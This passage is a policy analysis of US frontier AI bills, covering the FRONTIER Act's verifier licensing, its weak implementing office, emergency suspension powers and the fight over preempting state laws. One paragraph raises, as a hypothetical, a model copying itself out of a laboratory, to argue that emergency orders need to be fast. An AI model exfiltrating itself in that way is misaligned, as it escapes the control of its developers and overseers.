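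The verifiers would apply a looser test. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could disagree widely about that. The companies would also choose and pay their own verifiers. As a check, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers keeps the law flexible, because Congress does not have to write technical standards that would soon be out of date. That seems right, provided that whoever issues the licences is competent.

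### Seven weeks of haste

The office that would issue those licences is the weakest part of the July bill. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the office in a single line among its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The bill gives the office no budget or special hiring powers and very little power to charge fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, set up licensing and find people who could judge safety frameworks.

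The June draft had dealt with most of this. It gave the work to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill does not mention CAISI. Committee boundaries may explain the change, since the sponsors built the bill from the parts of the draft that belonged to the Energy and Commerce Committee, while CAISI's own bill was moving through the Science Committee. CAISI's bill still provides an office without powers, while the July bill provides powers with hardly any office to use them. CAISI was also losing people. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had left by late July, according to the LessWrong analysis.

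The proposal also improved in other respects during the same seven weeks. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and strengthened the auditing rules after hearing from outside groups. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing research group AVERI, had been worried by the June draft but called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The sponsors worked on the issues people were arguing about, and hardly anyone was arguing about how to staff an under secretary's office.

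A more serious fault is that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, the computing threshold would need to fall. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. As under SB 53, the company would not have to publish transparency reports on those models. A hostile Under Secretary could also try to raise the threshold until the law covered few companies. A court might eventually stop that, because the bill requires thresholds that cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk.

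Trahan has since begun to repair the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The revision would create an Office of AI Security under a head whom the Senate must confirm. A Democratic Senate could then reject an unsuitable nominee until at least January 2029. But it could not make the president nominate a good one, and he could leave the post empty or dismiss whoever held it. The proposed office would probably attract the same defenders as the July bill, plus a Senate committee with a stake in its leadership. How quickly the office can be set up will depend on how soon the text is ready. In the model, waiting a few weeks for a workable office would lose little.

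### Two less developed proposals

The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in early December, so its sponsors had not yet settled the wording that determines who runs an office, what it can order and how officials can correct its rules. Turning the June draft into a bill took seven weeks, even though the draft was already 269 pages long. An outline can attract supporters early, but starting from one is slow if Congress wants a law in the spring.

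In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, which would save the time needed to set up a licensing office but give the government less control over poor evaluators. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The obvious defender of such a law would be Anthropic, perhaps joined by other developers, because a company that helped to write a law has a reason to keep it, though mainly in the form that suits the company.

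Republican senators have put forward other approaches. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a duty of care that would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and assess risks regularly. Courts can enforce such a duty without a new office, so a president would find it harder to weaken. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, so they are poorly suited to catastrophic risks. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which stalled in September, and Kennedy's narrower bill on kill switches also had to start again in the new Congress.

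### Who would hold the emergency power?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

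For now, the official with that power would be Howard Lutnick, whom House Democrats have already promised to investigate. In a statement collected by Hendrix and Jackson, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, accused Lutnick and his department of a "corrupt abuse of power" over the chipmaker Nvidia. It would be strange for his party to give that department control over every frontier laboratory. The administration also removed Collin Burns from CAISI because of ties to Anthropic, so the fear that it might use an emergency order against a company it disliked is plausible.

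Without the law, though, the administration could still restrict models. In 2026 it put export controls on two Anthropic models without any statute written for the purpose, and in *The Flood*, Leicht describes American policy as a licensing regime "by executive fiat". The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could still cite other grounds, such as foreign espionage. Written findings, time limits and a hearing would still be better than improvised controls, even with an official whom the sponsors distrust.

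Anthropic's draft offers stronger protection against abuse because the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. But persuading a court takes time, and if a model is already copying itself out of a laboratory, a judge who needs a week to understand the evidence may be too slow. The FRONTIER Act allows an order first and an argument afterwards, and it gives verifiers a 72-hour deadline to report an imminent danger. This seems better for emergencies, and the 45-day limit keeps a mistaken or malicious first order from lasting long.

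The bill's other important safeguard is state enforcement. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue companies for breaches of the transparency, audit and verification duties. A hostile administration could not stop them, but it could fail to write the rules or license any verifiers, which would leave the largest companies with no licensed verifier to hire. Congress could guard against this with a default, for example by letting states license verifiers if the federal office has approved none within a year.

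### The preemption bargain

State enforcement matters partly because both versions of the bill would take something from the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, where development means what a developer does before release. The draft would not have affected rules on how people use released models, or general laws such as those on fraud.

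People disagreed about how this would affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A document from Trahan's office said the laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new federal standards. DLA Piper thought the clause could preempt all three. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. The clause would probably have replaced the state duties with similar federal ones rather than leaving the states free to add more.

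Leicht makes the best-known case for accepting the draft. He argues that it offered a national version of the most ambitious state laws, with better enforcement and money for CAISI, in return for preemption, which the industry had wanted for years. He thinks the safety gains were real and that safety groups should at least have weighed them against preemption. Instead, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and, by his account, ignored the safety provisions. He worries that politicians willing to make difficult trades for frontier safety will learn to keep quiet.

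Leicht attributes the groups' refusal to two decisions. They chose to wait because they expected rising public concern and new state laws to bring a better offer. They had also joined a broad alliance against preemption with child safety groups, labour unions and populists, most of whom would never trade state powers for a narrow law on frontier models. He does not call either choice unreasonable, and he admits that the June draft was probably never going to pass.

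The objections to preemption are also substantial. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In his view, states have acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI opposed passing the draft as written, though it thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an "excellent first step".

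California's later actions support the objectors. In November, the state's report recommended independent testing during training and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Both concern what a developer does before release, so the June draft would probably have blocked them for three years. The state could respond to the incidents of 2026 partly because Congress had not passed a law preempting state rules in the spring.

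The groups' bet on a better offer has also gone fairly well so far. The FRONTIER Act, which came seven weeks after the draft, has a much narrower preemption clause. It covers new state duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state could perhaps still cap recursive self-improvement or create a shutdown power. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the bill, as did Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. After the elections, the Democratic sponsor was no longer bargaining from the minority. But the bill protects nobody until it becomes law, and a public dispute over preemption may have lost it votes.

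The change also had drawbacks. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date for the preemption clause, whereas the June draft would have returned powers to the states after three years. It also leaves unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws, a question companies and states could spend years litigating. The summary refers to "new" state obligations but describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53.

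Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* shows how far the dispute has narrowed. The group still objects to preemption and the lack of any whistleblower channel. But the bill now includes versions of two of the group's published conditions for a federal framework, independent checks on developers and a clear procedure for pausing dangerous models.

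In the model, a federal law adds less protection if it preempts state laws. If state laws already provide 0.3 units of protection a year and a federal law providing 0.5 replaces them, the gain is only 0.2 units a year. If federal officials then refuse to carry out the new law, the country could lose up to 0.3 units a year. Enforcement by state attorneys general reduces that risk but does not remove it, because they can enforce only the federal duties as written.

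The timing of preemption may therefore matter as much as its scope. Congress could let state laws continue until the federal office has issued its rules and licensed enough verifiers. The federal chemicals law that Congress revised in 2016 is a rough precedent, because the Environmental Protection Agency generally has to start or finish work on a chemical before states lose the power to restrict it. Under a similar AI law, companies that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to press an unwilling administration to issue the rules and license verifiers. They might also press for the weakest rules that met the condition, so the statute would have to set out what the rules must contain at minimum.

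Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws suggests that he would most want a bill to preempt those laws. Democrats can therefore offer preemption in exchange for his signature, but they can make that concession only once. Making it for a law that his own officials could neglect until 2029 would be a poor trade, but it could be worth offering a narrow version that takes effect only when federal rules are working.

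### Acting without the president's signature

Some quick measures avoid this problem because Congress can take them without the president's approval. For example, Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI, and Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers. Either committee could subpoena companies and officials, collect evidence on incidents and prepare a bill for 2029. It could also ask the Commerce Department why CAISI's reports stopped.

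Select committees are easy to create and easy to end. House Democrats created one on global warming in 2007, after winning control of the House, and Republicans let it end when they took over in 2011. Democrats created another climate committee in 2019, and Republicans let it end in 2023. A select committee on AI should therefore publish its evidence as it goes and give its technical staff a route into permanent offices, such as Congress's audit office. Congress could also reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, whose founding law it never repealed. It would have to fund the office through a spending bill, which the president could block only by vetoing the whole bill.

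Sponsors can use the same method for larger measures. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it lacked a change he wanted to the law on internet platforms. Congress overrode him within ten days, with many Republicans voting against him, because both parties wanted the rest of the bill. A standalone AI safety law would be much less likely to win the votes of eleven Republican senators. Codifying CAISI would suit the defence bill, since the proposal has support in both parties and the office tests for cyber and biological risks. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would be much harder to include, because it could lose the defence bill votes in both parties.
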